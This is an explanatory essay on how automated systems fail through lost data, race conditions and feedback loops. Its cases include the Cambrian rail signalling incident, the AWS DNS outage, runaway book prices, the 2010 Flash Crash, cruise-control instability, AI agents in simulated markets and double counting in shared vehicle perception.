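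Before reopening the line, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list. The two matched, and the terminal's unlock button was active, so the signallers let trains run again at about 11:19 pm. The next morning, three trains crossed the affected section and no driver reported a problem. At about 10:02 am, a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction at roughly 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported a fault with the display.

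The safety design depended on the signallers' comparison. European rules required the highest of four safety levels, or about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The restrictions server met only the second level, and its designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could work only if the terminal received its data independently of the upload to the radio block centre. But the terminal's data and the upload both went through the thread that had stopped, so the same fault removed the restrictions and prevented signallers from seeing that they were missing.

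RAIB found no written requirement for separate data paths. It also found that a useful requirement had been lost between two specifications. The system specification required the radio block centre to send all current restrictions in regular cycles and the display to update continuously from them. Engineers in France used this document to write a software specification for colleagues in Spain, but the new document omitted the requirement.

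### Fresh checks and version numbers

If Enactor 1 had checked its plan again just before writing it, it would probably have noticed that the plan was far out of date. But a later check only shortens the time between the check and the write. Kleppmann (2016) points out in *How to do distributed locking* that a program can pause between the two, for example while it frees up memory. A write can also arrive late at storage. In one incident at GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, the network delayed data by about 90 seconds.

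To close the gap completely, the check and the write have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, tested this on a simplified version of the AWS system, with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker is a program that searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks a stated rule. It found a case in which the faster Enactor applied plan 4, the slower one then applied plan 3, and the faster one's clean-up deleted plan 3 while it was live. Making the critical steps indivisible fixed the model. Younas had no access to AWS's internal design, so the result supports the remedy for the flaw that AWS described but doesn't prove that it would work in the real system. The remedy also gives up an advantage of separate steps, which, Demirbas notes, let the Enactors work in parallel and avoid long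 waits.

Younas also tested a simpler rule, that the live plan must never be deleted. This rule also failed in the model, but if the clean-up program had enforced it, DynamoDB would have run briefly on an old plan instead of losing all its addresses. The program would need to check and delete in one step, or another Enactor could make the plan live between the check and the deletion.

With version numbers, the storage checks whether a write is out of date, so the writer doesn't have to. Kleppmann gives the example of two programs that take turns to hold a lease on a file. The first receives the lease with the number 33, then pauses for so long that the lease expires. The second receives number 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and tries to write with number 33, the storage rejects the write because it has already processed one with number 34. This works however long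 the first program paused, and even if it hasn't detected that its lease expired. Engineers call such a number a fencing token. The etcd project, which develops a data store for distributed systems, offers a pair of small programs that reproduce the problem and this solution.

On the night of the AWS outage, storage that enforced version numbers would have rejected plan 110 once plan 145 had been applied. Route 53 could probably have supported this. According to Kazuya's transcript, every update began by deleting and recreating the Enactor's lock record, and the whole update failed if that record was not what the Enactor expected. This check confirmed who held the lock but not how old the plan was. A second record containing the latest plan's number could have been checked in the same way.

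The drawback of a strict rule is that when operators want an older plan back, they would have to copy its contents into a new plan with a higher number. The numbers also have to keep rising, unlike the ARPANET's, which restarted at 0 after 63.

Version numbers would not have helped the support site, because the invalid answers were new. They also would not have restored the Cambrian restrictions, because the radio block centre had lost its data and no process with an outdated version had overwritten it.

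### When should information expire?

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a way for networked computers to keep local copies of shared files without using outdated ones, even when some machines go silent. A computer may rely on its copy for a fixed time, called a lease. If someone else wants to change the file and the file server cannot reach the computer holding the lease, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out. The paper states that "non-Byzantine" failures affect performance but not correctness, so its guarantee covers computers that crash or lose contact, but not ones that send false information.

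Lease expiry also depends on timekeeping. A clock that jumps forward can end a lease early, and a paused program may resume and keep acting after its lease has expired. Kleppmann therefore recommends using fencing tokens as well as expiry wherever a mistake would corrupt data.

AWS's Enactors already had locks that expired, so a crashed Enactor could not block the others forever. But a new lock did not ensure that the plan was current. An expiry time on the plan itself would have helped, provided that Route 53 enforced it when the Enactor wrote the plan. Letting the live plan expire would have been dangerous, though, because DynamoDB could have lost its addresses if the Planner had failed for an hour and produced no new plan.

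Lease expiry on the physical servers protected customers when the manager lost track of a server's state, but it also meant that a three-hour database outage left the manager with more leases than it could renew in time. Longer leases would have reduced the backlog but delayed the detection of servers that had really failed. Spreading out the renewals would have allowed recovery without a restart. AWS has promised to test the manager's recovery procedure and to limit incoming work in its network-settings system based on queue length.

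The Cambrian incident shows that a train's permission to proceed should lapse unless it is renewed, because a stopped train is usually safe, while a speed restriction should stay in force until someone removes it. Every restart of the radio block centre erased its temporary restrictions, and the line could reopen without them. If each green flag on the signallers' terminal had turned red after ten seconds without fresh data from the centre, the signallers would have known that something was wrong.

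### Confirmation in place of silence

If the sender must always report, even when there is nothing new, a missing report is no longer ambiguous to the receiver. After a restart, the radio block centre could have withheld permissions until it received either a list of restrictions or an explicit statement that there were none. A stopped thread would then have delayed the trains instead of letting them run too fast.

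Positive confirmation has to cover the right thing. The half-second messages on the Cambrian system confirmed only that the links worked. RAIB concluded that either separate paths for the upload and the display, or monitoring of the thread that carried the data, would have prevented the loss. Simon French, the chief inspector at the time, said in a RAIB statement that digital railways have to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

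Other railways had already avoided the problem. Engineers developing a French high-speed line with a related system moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory, mainly so that track staff would not have to verify them after each restart. The supplier did not make the same change on the Cambrian lines because it believed the signallers' check was sufficient. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the British rail regulator, includes an account from HS1, the high-speed line that serves London St Pancras. When HS1's control system restarts, it rebuilds its display from the equipment that applies the restrictions. If that equipment restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area.

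The Cambrian lines now use permanent memory too. Stewart reports that it has been in service since May 2022 and that tests showed it had eliminated the 2017 failure. Until then, staff had to follow slower procedures after a restart. At first they re-entered all restrictions by hand and sent a test train to verify them. Later they triggered a second restart and checked the upload with a separate data logger.

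Positive confirmation is harder to add to DNS, where an empty reply is often correct. A program could keep its last working address for DynamoDB and try it after an empty reply. This would have helped in October 2025, because the load balancers still worked. But an operator may remove an address on purpose, for example because the equipment behind it is failing, and a program that kept using the address would defeat the purpose of removing it. Confirmation would not have helped the support site, since it did receive an answer.

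### Limits on automated removal

After the outage, AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause traffic to move out of a zone. Such a limit makes sense because the checks may be at fault when a large share of the equipment seems to fail at once. If each of 20 machines independently has a 1% chance of being down at any moment, the chance that ten or more are down together is far below one in a trillion. If a health check reports that ten are down, the likely explanation is a shared cause, which could be the health check itself.

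The limit would have helped on the morning of 20 October, when most of the removed equipment could have carried traffic. A built-in limit would have taken effect at once, whereas engineers turned off automatic removal for the same purpose nearly three hours after their monitoring had detected the problem.

A similar limit on the DNS clean-up could have prevented the event. The clean-up removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in one operation, and there is no ordinary reason to do that to a database in use. AWS said it would add protections against incorrect plans, but checking plans alone would not be enough, because Enactor 1's plan was a valid list of load balancers and the harm came from deleting it. The limit has to apply to the resulting directory entry, whichever program changes it.

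On the Cambrian lines, the equivalent would be a rule that no automatic process may cancel all the temporary restrictions at once. The radio block centre could not have applied such a rule, because after the restart it had no record of how many restrictions had been in place. It would first have needed the permanent memory that later solved the problem.

Limits on automatic removal cause trouble when many machines really have failed together. If a power failure disables every machine in a zone, a load balancer that may remove only a few of them will keep sending customers to machines that are down. Engineers can set the limit high enough to allow the removal of one whole zone and require a person to approve anything beyond that. An application that needs all its zones to handle normal traffic would still be short of capacity.

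## How can correctly working programs drive one another to extremes?

The health checks that kept removing and restoring working equipment during the AWS outage were part of a feedback loop, in which a program's output comes back to it through other programs. Whether such a loop settles down depends largely on its loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. There are no public figures for calculating the outage's loop gain, but there are for two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million.

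### The booksellers

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory searched Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the two prices and worked out how each was set (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). About once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

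The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so they doubled in about three rounds. The table applies the two factors to the first price Eisen saw.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

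The last figure matches the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April.

Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so some buyers might pay extra to order from it, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. But each program set its price based only on the other's price, and neither had an upper limit.

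On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 four days later. Apparently someone had corrected the price but left the loop running.

If a loop has gain *g*, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *gⁿ* after *n* rounds. The disturbance grows if the absolute value of *g* is above 1 and dies out if the absolute value is below 1. If the programs overreact in opposite directions, *g* is negative and the disturbance swings back and forth.

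A gain below 1 would not have given the book a sensible price either, because neither rule tied the price to the cost of a book. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted towards zero, halving about every thousand rounds. In a loop that does tie the price to a reference value, the gain determines whether the gap between the two grows or shrinks.

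### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

The report traces the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same company,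 made partly by hand and with limits on price and time, had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold small positions, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, and from 2:41 pm they sold about 2,000 of them. Their trading also raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

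As a simplified calculation, suppose each contract the fund sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in total, as traders resell it to one another. The program then sells 0.09 × *m* more contracts in the next minute for each one it sold. If *m* is more than about 11, the loop gain is above 1 and the program's sales grow from one minute to the next.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, as the price fell another 1.7%, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, or one for every 135 traded. This showed that volume had become a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. The ratio isn't *m*, since the fund's sales didn't cause all of this trading.

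At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

In the stock market, trading firms' programs paused automatically after sudden price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to consider whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few securities. With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm.

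Each firm that paused trading protected itself, but its withdrawal made the next sale move the price further. This strengthened the feedback loop for everyone still trading.

### Which loop mattered?

Researchers still disagree about how much each part contributed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price just before it moved. The Journal of Finance version puts more weight on how few contracts these traders held. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, against a sell order of 75,000. The high-frequency traders' trading pattern was also statistically the same during the crash as on the three days before it,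 so a search for malfunctioning programs would have missed them.

Menkveld and Yueshen propose a different mechanism in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Arbitrageurs normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive, which links the futures and stock markets. If they stop, a large seller in one market has to rely on the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for such a breakdown suggestive. It is hard to reconcile with the regulators' interviews, in which arbitrage firms said they were still buying E-minis and selling shares as prices fell.

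Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond. They found the official account consistent with the data. They doubt a later government allegation that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, helped cause the crash with orders he didn't intend to have filled. His orders were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices.

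They also question whether the pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system labelled these trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices, and returned once the labels showed that the reports were late. This explanation is preliminary, and the delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading.

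These explanations could all be true, and no one can rerun the afternoon without the fund's order or the pause. The trading programs are also secret, so researchers can't calculate the loop gain as Eisen did. The evidence best supports the large sale as the trigger. It is weaker on what ended the crash, because the pause and the correction of the data came so close together.

### Braking in a line of cars

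The same mathematics applies to a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. When the first car slows down, each car behind reacts to the one in front of it. Engineers call the line string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. The factor by which the disturbance changes from one car to the next corresponds to the loop gain. For string stability, this factor must be no more than 1 for both slow and fast changes of speed.

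Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018 over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found all seven string unstable, meaning that changes in speed can grow as they pass down a line of cars, at both the shortest and the longest following distance. They then drove seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and every car braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, close to the booksellers' 1.27 per round.

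In their model, a car's acceleration is the sum of two terms:

- *k₁* × (actual gap − desired gap)
- *k₂* × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the car's speed multiplied by a following time *T*. If sensor delay is ignored, the line is string stable only if *k₁T*² + 2*k₂T* is at least 2. At the shortest setting on the car in the road test, *k₁* was 0.052, *k₂* was 0.338 and *T* was 0.82 seconds, which gives about 0.6. The longest setting raised *T* to 2.05 seconds but also weakened both reactions, so the result rose only to about 0.7.

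If the car kept the short setting's stronger reactions, it would need a following time of about 2.5 seconds. At 50 mph, the gap would grow from 26 metres to about 64, so fewer cars would fit on the road. Sensor delay, close to a second in this car, increases the required gap further.

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) found another commercial system unstable, but it cautions that human drivers may amplify disturbances too. Such instability therefore doesn't prove that cruise control makes traffic worse.

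A radio link between cars can make short gaps workable. If the car ahead sends a V2X message when it brakes, the follower can brake at once instead of waiting for the gap to shrink. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cars achieved string stability, though no car then on sale had this feature.

If the radio link fails, the follower has only its own sensors but is still driving at a gap chosen for a car with a working link. It can open the gap only by slowing down, which creates a new disturbance for the cars behind. Because radio messages get lost at random, *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2017) uses a weaker condition, "mean string stability", which applies only to average behavior.

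A platoon of cars that dampens disturbances on average can still amplify them when many links fail together. Suppose a disturbance shrinks to 0.9 times its size between two cars whose link works, and grows to 1.23 times its size where the link has failed. If links fail independently, the disturbance still shrinks on average as long as fewer than about 30% of them are down. But if interference on one stretch of road cuts off the whole line at once, the disturbance quadruples over seven cars.

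### Markets of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can measure what researchers could not see in 2010, because the experimenter knows the pricing rule and can run the market again. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, set up markets in which six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The forecasts set the price:

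price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If the average forecast is 10 too high, the price is only about 9.5 too high, so the rule slightly reduces errors. The agents can still amplify errors by extrapolating. If the last price was 10 above the fundamental value and they forecast that the next will be 20 above it, the price rises to 19 above, a loop gain of 1.9. Any forecast that multiplies the last deviation by more than 1.05 makes the deviation grow.

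The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. When all six agents ran on the same model, four of the 15 models always produced bubbles, one did so in 40% of runs and ten never did. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Three of the models that avoided bubbles forecast prices at or very close to 60 throughout.

Mixing the models removed this predictability. In a market of six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. The price rose well above 650, which could not have happened if the two models that normally forecast 60 had kept doing so instead of starting to follow the trend.

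The researchers placed one such model among five agents running on Qwen3-14B, which produces bubbles. They tried Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and both stopped forecasting 60 once it earned them little. GPT-5 Mini blended its forecasts with more cautious ones and damped the swings. Gemini-3-Flash predicted what the other agents would predict, earned considerably more and made the swings sharper. Developers have since released more capable models, but capability alone may not help, since the better forecaster of the two destabilised the market.

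Agents that trade on the gap between price and value have the opposite effect. In a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price stayed closer to fair value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This result depends on the agents having accurate information. If they all shared a wrong estimate of the value, their trades would push the price towards it just as efficiently.

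*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) varied how trading agents reacted to price in a simulated market. Agents whose model sold when prices fell caused a crash after a shock that the market would otherwise have absorbed. Agents based on a model called Luna, which did not trade on price changes alone, left the market as stable as it was without them.

Nobody has yet measured such a loop in a live market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in real trading. Experimental evidence on herding is mixed. AI agents copied one another less than people did in Federal Reserve experiments, but similar instructions led agents to trade alike in another study.

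### Bounds, damping and rate limits

With a price ceiling of $200, both booksellers' programs would have raised their prices to about $200 and kept them there, which is harmless but still wrong. A bound limits the size of the error but does not change the gain. Saxena and colleagues capped forecasts at 1,000, so the price could not exceed about 955, but bubbles still rose to nearly 16 times the fundamental value. A bound is useful only if it is close to the right answer, so somebody has to know roughly what that is.

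Damping reduces the gain itself. Suppose bordeebook had weighted its old rule and a fixed estimate of $50 equally. The loop gain would have fallen to 0.63, and its price would have settled at about $68 from any starting point. This works because the $50 comes from outside the loop. If each program had instead moved halfway towards its usual target every day, prices would have risen more slowly but without end. The drawback of damping is a slower response to real changes, such as a sudden shortage of the book, or, on the road, the longer gap between cars.

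Rate limits give people more time to notice a runaway price. A $40 book whose price rises 27% a day reaches $23.7 million in eight weeks. If increases were limited to 10% a day, it would take about 20 weeks. The limit helps only if someone looks at the price during those weeks, and nobody at either company seems to have looked during the first eight.

The fund's program in 2010 also limited its rate of selling, to 9% of trading volume, but its own sales helped to raise that volume. A fixed limit of 250 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over five hours, leaving the fund exposed all afternoon to the falling prices it was selling to protect itself from.

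### When the halts became the problem

A trading halt briefly interrupts the feedback loop between programs. During the exchange's five-second pause in 2010, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place, so programs had no new prices to react to. An auction then matched the waiting orders and set a new starting price. In their 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more short pauses like this, with coordinated reopening.

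The SEC approved a mechanism for individual shares called "Limit Up-Limit Down" in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. It blocks trades outside a band around a recent reference price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The mechanism had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a sell-off in China. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts that day. About 85% of them were in exchange-traded funds, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

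These funds hold baskets of shares, and people trade the funds themselves like shares. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price near the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need current prices for both and the ability to trade both. A halt in either one removes a price and blocks half of the trade. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

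The reference prices made things worse. If a fund had no trade in the opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell as the reference price. Suppose a fund is worth $48, but the offers are $20 and $50. The midpoint is $35, and a band of 10% allows trades only between $31.50 and $38.50. A trade at $48 is outside the band, so the mechanism halts the fund just as its price is recovering. According to the SEC's summary, the exchanges' analysis found that most halts were in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

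The trouble began before the halts. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the halts followed a surge in trading together with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Funds that closely tracked the S&P 500 and funds with little regular trading were both more likely to be halted. Over a thousand separate halts then removed the prices that arbitrageurs needed to bring buyers back.

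Halting linked products together avoids part of this problem. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the Chicago exchange's current mechanism, which suspends a whole group of related futures when the leading one moves too fast and also pauses the matching options, so nobody has to price one product from another that has stopped. But the exchange can halt only the products it runs, and a pause in Chicago still leaves share traders elsewhere without a futures price.

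## What goes wrong when vehicles share what they perceive?

A moving car has to keep acting on whatever information it has, whereas traders who lost a reliable price in 2010 or 2015 could stop trading. The car's cameras and radar can't see through a truck in front of it, but other cars can send it what their sensors detect. If car A sends this data to car B, B depends on A for the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians as well as for A's own position. B can also introduce new errors when it combines A's data with its own.

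### From one car's sensors to another's map

A basic safety message describes only the car that sends it, while a cooperative perception message lists the objects that the sender has detected. For each object, it gives a position relative to the sender, a speed, the time of measurement and a covariance matrix, which is a table of the uncertainty in the position and speed. The sender signs the list like its other V2X messages, so the signature proves who sent it but not that the objects exist.

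Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, describe what the receiver does with the list:

1. **Alignment.** Car B converts A's relative positions to its own map and adjusts for the time that has passed. To do this it uses the position that A reports for itself, so an error in A's satellite position shifts every object on the list by the same amount.
2. **Association.** B groups the reports that seem to describe the same object, whether they come from its own sensors or from other cars.
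3. **Fusion.** B merges the reports in each group into one estimate.

Cars that broadcast their own position are already on sale. Volkswagen has built the necessary radio into the Golf in Europe since late 2019. Sharing data about detected objects is at an earlier stage in 2026. The American standard dates from 2022 and the European one from 2023, and most evidence on how well it works comes from simulations. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, treat a highway where half the vehicles share their detections as a plausible near-future case.

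### Counting one measurement eight times

Variance is the usual measure of uncertainty. It is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. A car can merge two independent estimates by adding their precisions and averaging their positions, with more weight on the more precise one. For example, merging two independent measurements that each have a variance of 4 square metres gives a variance of 2 square metres.

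Suppose car A measures the position of a stopped truck with a variance of 4 square metres, or a standard deviation of 2 metres. Car B can't see the truck. A sends its estimate to B, which adopts it. B then sends the estimate back, and A merges it with its own as if B had measured the truck separately. The table gives precision as a multiple of a single measurement's precision.

| Message | Direction | A's precision | B's precision | Receiver's standard deviation |
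|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 | A to B | 1 | 1 | 2.00 m |
| 2 | B to A | 2 | 1 | 1.41 m |
| 3 | A to B | 2 | 3 | 1.15 m |
| 4 | B to A | 5 | 3 | 0.89 m |
| 5 | A to B | 5 | 8 | 0.71 m |

The latest precision follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. After five messages, B's standard deviation is 0.71 metres, although nobody has measured the truck again. If the cars send a message every tenth of a second, the latest precision reaches 89 after one second and the standard deviation falls to 0.21 metres.

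The estimated position hasn't changed, so the exchange does no harm until new evidence arrives. Suppose the estimate was 3 metres off, and B's radar now measures the truck's true position with a variance of 1. If B still used the correct variance of 4 for the old estimate, it would give its radar 80% of the weight and end up 0.6 metres off. After the five messages, it gives the radar a third of the weight and ends up 2 metres off.

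This feedback loop resembles those in the markets, but it amplifies certainty rather than price. It can form because a car may send estimates that already include data from other cars, as Mohammadisarab and colleagues point out. If every car sent only its own sensors' measurements, B couldn't send A's data back to A. But B also couldn't pass on A's warning about the truck to a car out of A's radio range.

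Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, call the problem "rumor propagation" or "double counting". The exact solution is to subtract the information the two estimates share. In the example, A would calculate 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its precision would not change. Subtracting shared information requires each car to record where each piece of its information came from, which becomes cumbersome in a large network.

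### The price of caution

Covariance intersection is a way to merge two estimates without knowing how much they share. If car A's estimate is *x*ₐ with variance *P*ₐ, and car B's is *x*ᵦ with variance *P*ᵦ, the merged estimate *x* and its variance *P* are given by:

- 1/*P* = *ω*/*P*ₐ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*ᵦ
- *x*/*P* = *ω* × *x*ₐ/*P*ₐ + (1 − *ω*) × *x*ᵦ/*P*ᵦ

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver usually picks the value that minimizes *P*. Because the two weights add to 1, the method averages the precisions instead of adding them. For the truck, both variances are 4, so 1/*P* = *ω*/4 + (1 − *ω*)/4 = 1/4. The variance stays at 4 however many messages the cars exchange.

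It also stays at 4 if B measured the truck independently, although the correct answer would then be 2. The method can't distinguish an independent measurement from a repetition of the first, so it treats both as repetitions. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, the best choice of *ω* keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other.

The method does better with two or more quantities, but it still wastes information. In an example from Funk and colleagues, one estimate has variances of 3 and 1 in two directions, and the other has 1 and 4. Merging them with a single weight gives variances of about 1.6 and 1.5. If errors in the two directions are known to be independent, the receiver can choose a weight for each direction and get 1 and 1. In their simulation of 16 agents tracking 20 targets, separate weights reduced the average error by 33%.

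Covariance intersection also relies on each car to state its own uncertainty correctly. If A's satellite receiver is 10 metres off but reports a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the merged estimate will also understate the uncertainty. The method prevents repeated information from making an estimate seem more certain, but it can't correct an estimate that was too certain from the start.

### Agreement without evidence

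A simulated search shows how double counting can affect a whole group of agents. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the corners of a grid of 2,500 cells with one hidden target. Each agent tracked the probability that the target was in each cell, saw only the 25 cells around it and moved one cell per step towards the most likely cell. The group had 200 steps to bring two, three or all four agents to the target. The researchers compared four ways of communicating under different rates of message loss and delay, running 1,000 searches in each of 108 conditions.

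| What agents sent | Success, two agents needed | Success, all four needed | Messages per search, two needed | Failures in which agents agreed, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 2% | 0 | |
| Their best guess, every step | 39% | 39% | 1,856 | 96% |
| Their five likeliest cells, every step | 64% | 61% | 1,537 | 99% |
| Their five likeliest cells, only after a marked change in certainty | 73% | 70% | 19 | 6% |

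Richer messages helped the agents find the target, but when a search failed, they nearly always held almost identical beliefs. The sensors in the simulation never gave a false reading, so the false agreement came from the communication. Receivers gave more weight to more certain senders. An agent that favoured one cell therefore pulled the others towards that cell, and their replies reinforced its belief.

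The last method interrupts this loop by having an agent send a message only if the entropy of its belief has changed by a set amount since its last message. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many cells and low when it is concentrated in a few. Successful searches with two agents took 94 steps on average instead of 86.

The measure of agreement counts any failed search in which the agents' beliefs were similar, so it may include some where they were all equally unsure. Cars also differ from these agents because they keep taking new measurements of the same objects, which can correct a shared error. But cars that broadcast merged estimates ten times a second communicate in the way that produced the most false agreement among the agents.

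Sending fewer messages would bring back the problem from the Cambrian lines, where a receiver couldn't tell "nothing new" from a failed sender. Cars could avoid both problems by sending messages regularly and marking which measurements are new. Each message already includes the time of measurement, so a receiver could count each measurement once, provided the sender hadn't merged it with others.

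### Ghost cars on a simulated highway

Before merging two reports, a car must determine whether they describe the same object. If it wrongly treats them as two, its map will contain a ghost object, a vehicle that isn't where the map shows it.

Mohammadisarab and colleagues measured how sharing detections affects cars' awareness of other vehicles in over 1,000 simulations of a 5-kilometre highway with four lanes and 60 vehicles per kilometre. Half of the vehicles shared their detections every tenth of a second. The researchers counted a car as aware of another vehicle if its merged estimate of that vehicle's position was accurate to within 5 metres. With error-free sensors but no sharing, cars were aware of about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked their view of the rest. With ideal sharing, awareness rose to about 98% and stayed there out to 500 metres.

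The researchers then added errors. When sensors were accurate but satellite positioning errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres, awareness fell by only about 3 percentage points, but the car's map contained about one extra object in each 50-metre distance range. At this traffic density, each range holds about six real vehicles, counting both ahead and behind. With very noisy sensors, whose typical error was 5 metres for an object 100 metres away, the map contained about four extra objects per range. Awareness with sharing was around 75%, still well above the 50% that cars reached at short range with noisy sensors alone.

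Suppose two cars report the same vehicle, and the error in each car's estimate of its own position has a standard deviation of 2 metres along each horizontal axis. Roughly one time in five, the two reports will be more than 5 metres apart, about the length of a car. A program that matches reports by distance may then count one vehicle as two.

Ghosts also appeared when the data were accurate. *Fusion or Confusion?* traces these to a rule in the matching program that a group may contain only one report from each sender. The rule is sensible because a sender that lists two vehicles presumably saw two. But if A reports two cars driving close together, B's program may put the wrong report in the group for a car that B can see. The right report then can't join the group because A already has a report in it, so the program leaves it on its own and B's map shows an extra car. With accurate data,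 these ghosts appeared only within the range of B's own sensors, where B had to match received reports with its own.

Both studies used covariance intersection to merge the reports within each group, but this couldn't prevent the ghosts because the program had already put reports in the wrong groups.

Mohammadisarab and colleagues also varied the share of vehicles with V2X from none to all. As more vehicles sent data, cars became aware of more real vehicles but also saw more ghosts, especially when sensors were noisy. Larger satellite positioning errors reduced awareness by only about 2% but strongly affected the number of ghosts. A test that measured only how many real vehicles a car detects would therefore have missed most of the harm.

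The simulated cars merged each set of reports without using earlier ones. A production car could ignore an object until it had appeared several times in a row, which would remove ghosts that flicker in and out. This filter would not remove ghosts caused by a steady satellite positioning error, such as occurs between tall buildings, and it would delay the response to a real pedestrian. The 2025 study also counts a real vehicle as a ghost if its estimated position is more than 5 metres off, so some of the ghosts it counts are real vehicles with inaccurate position estimates.

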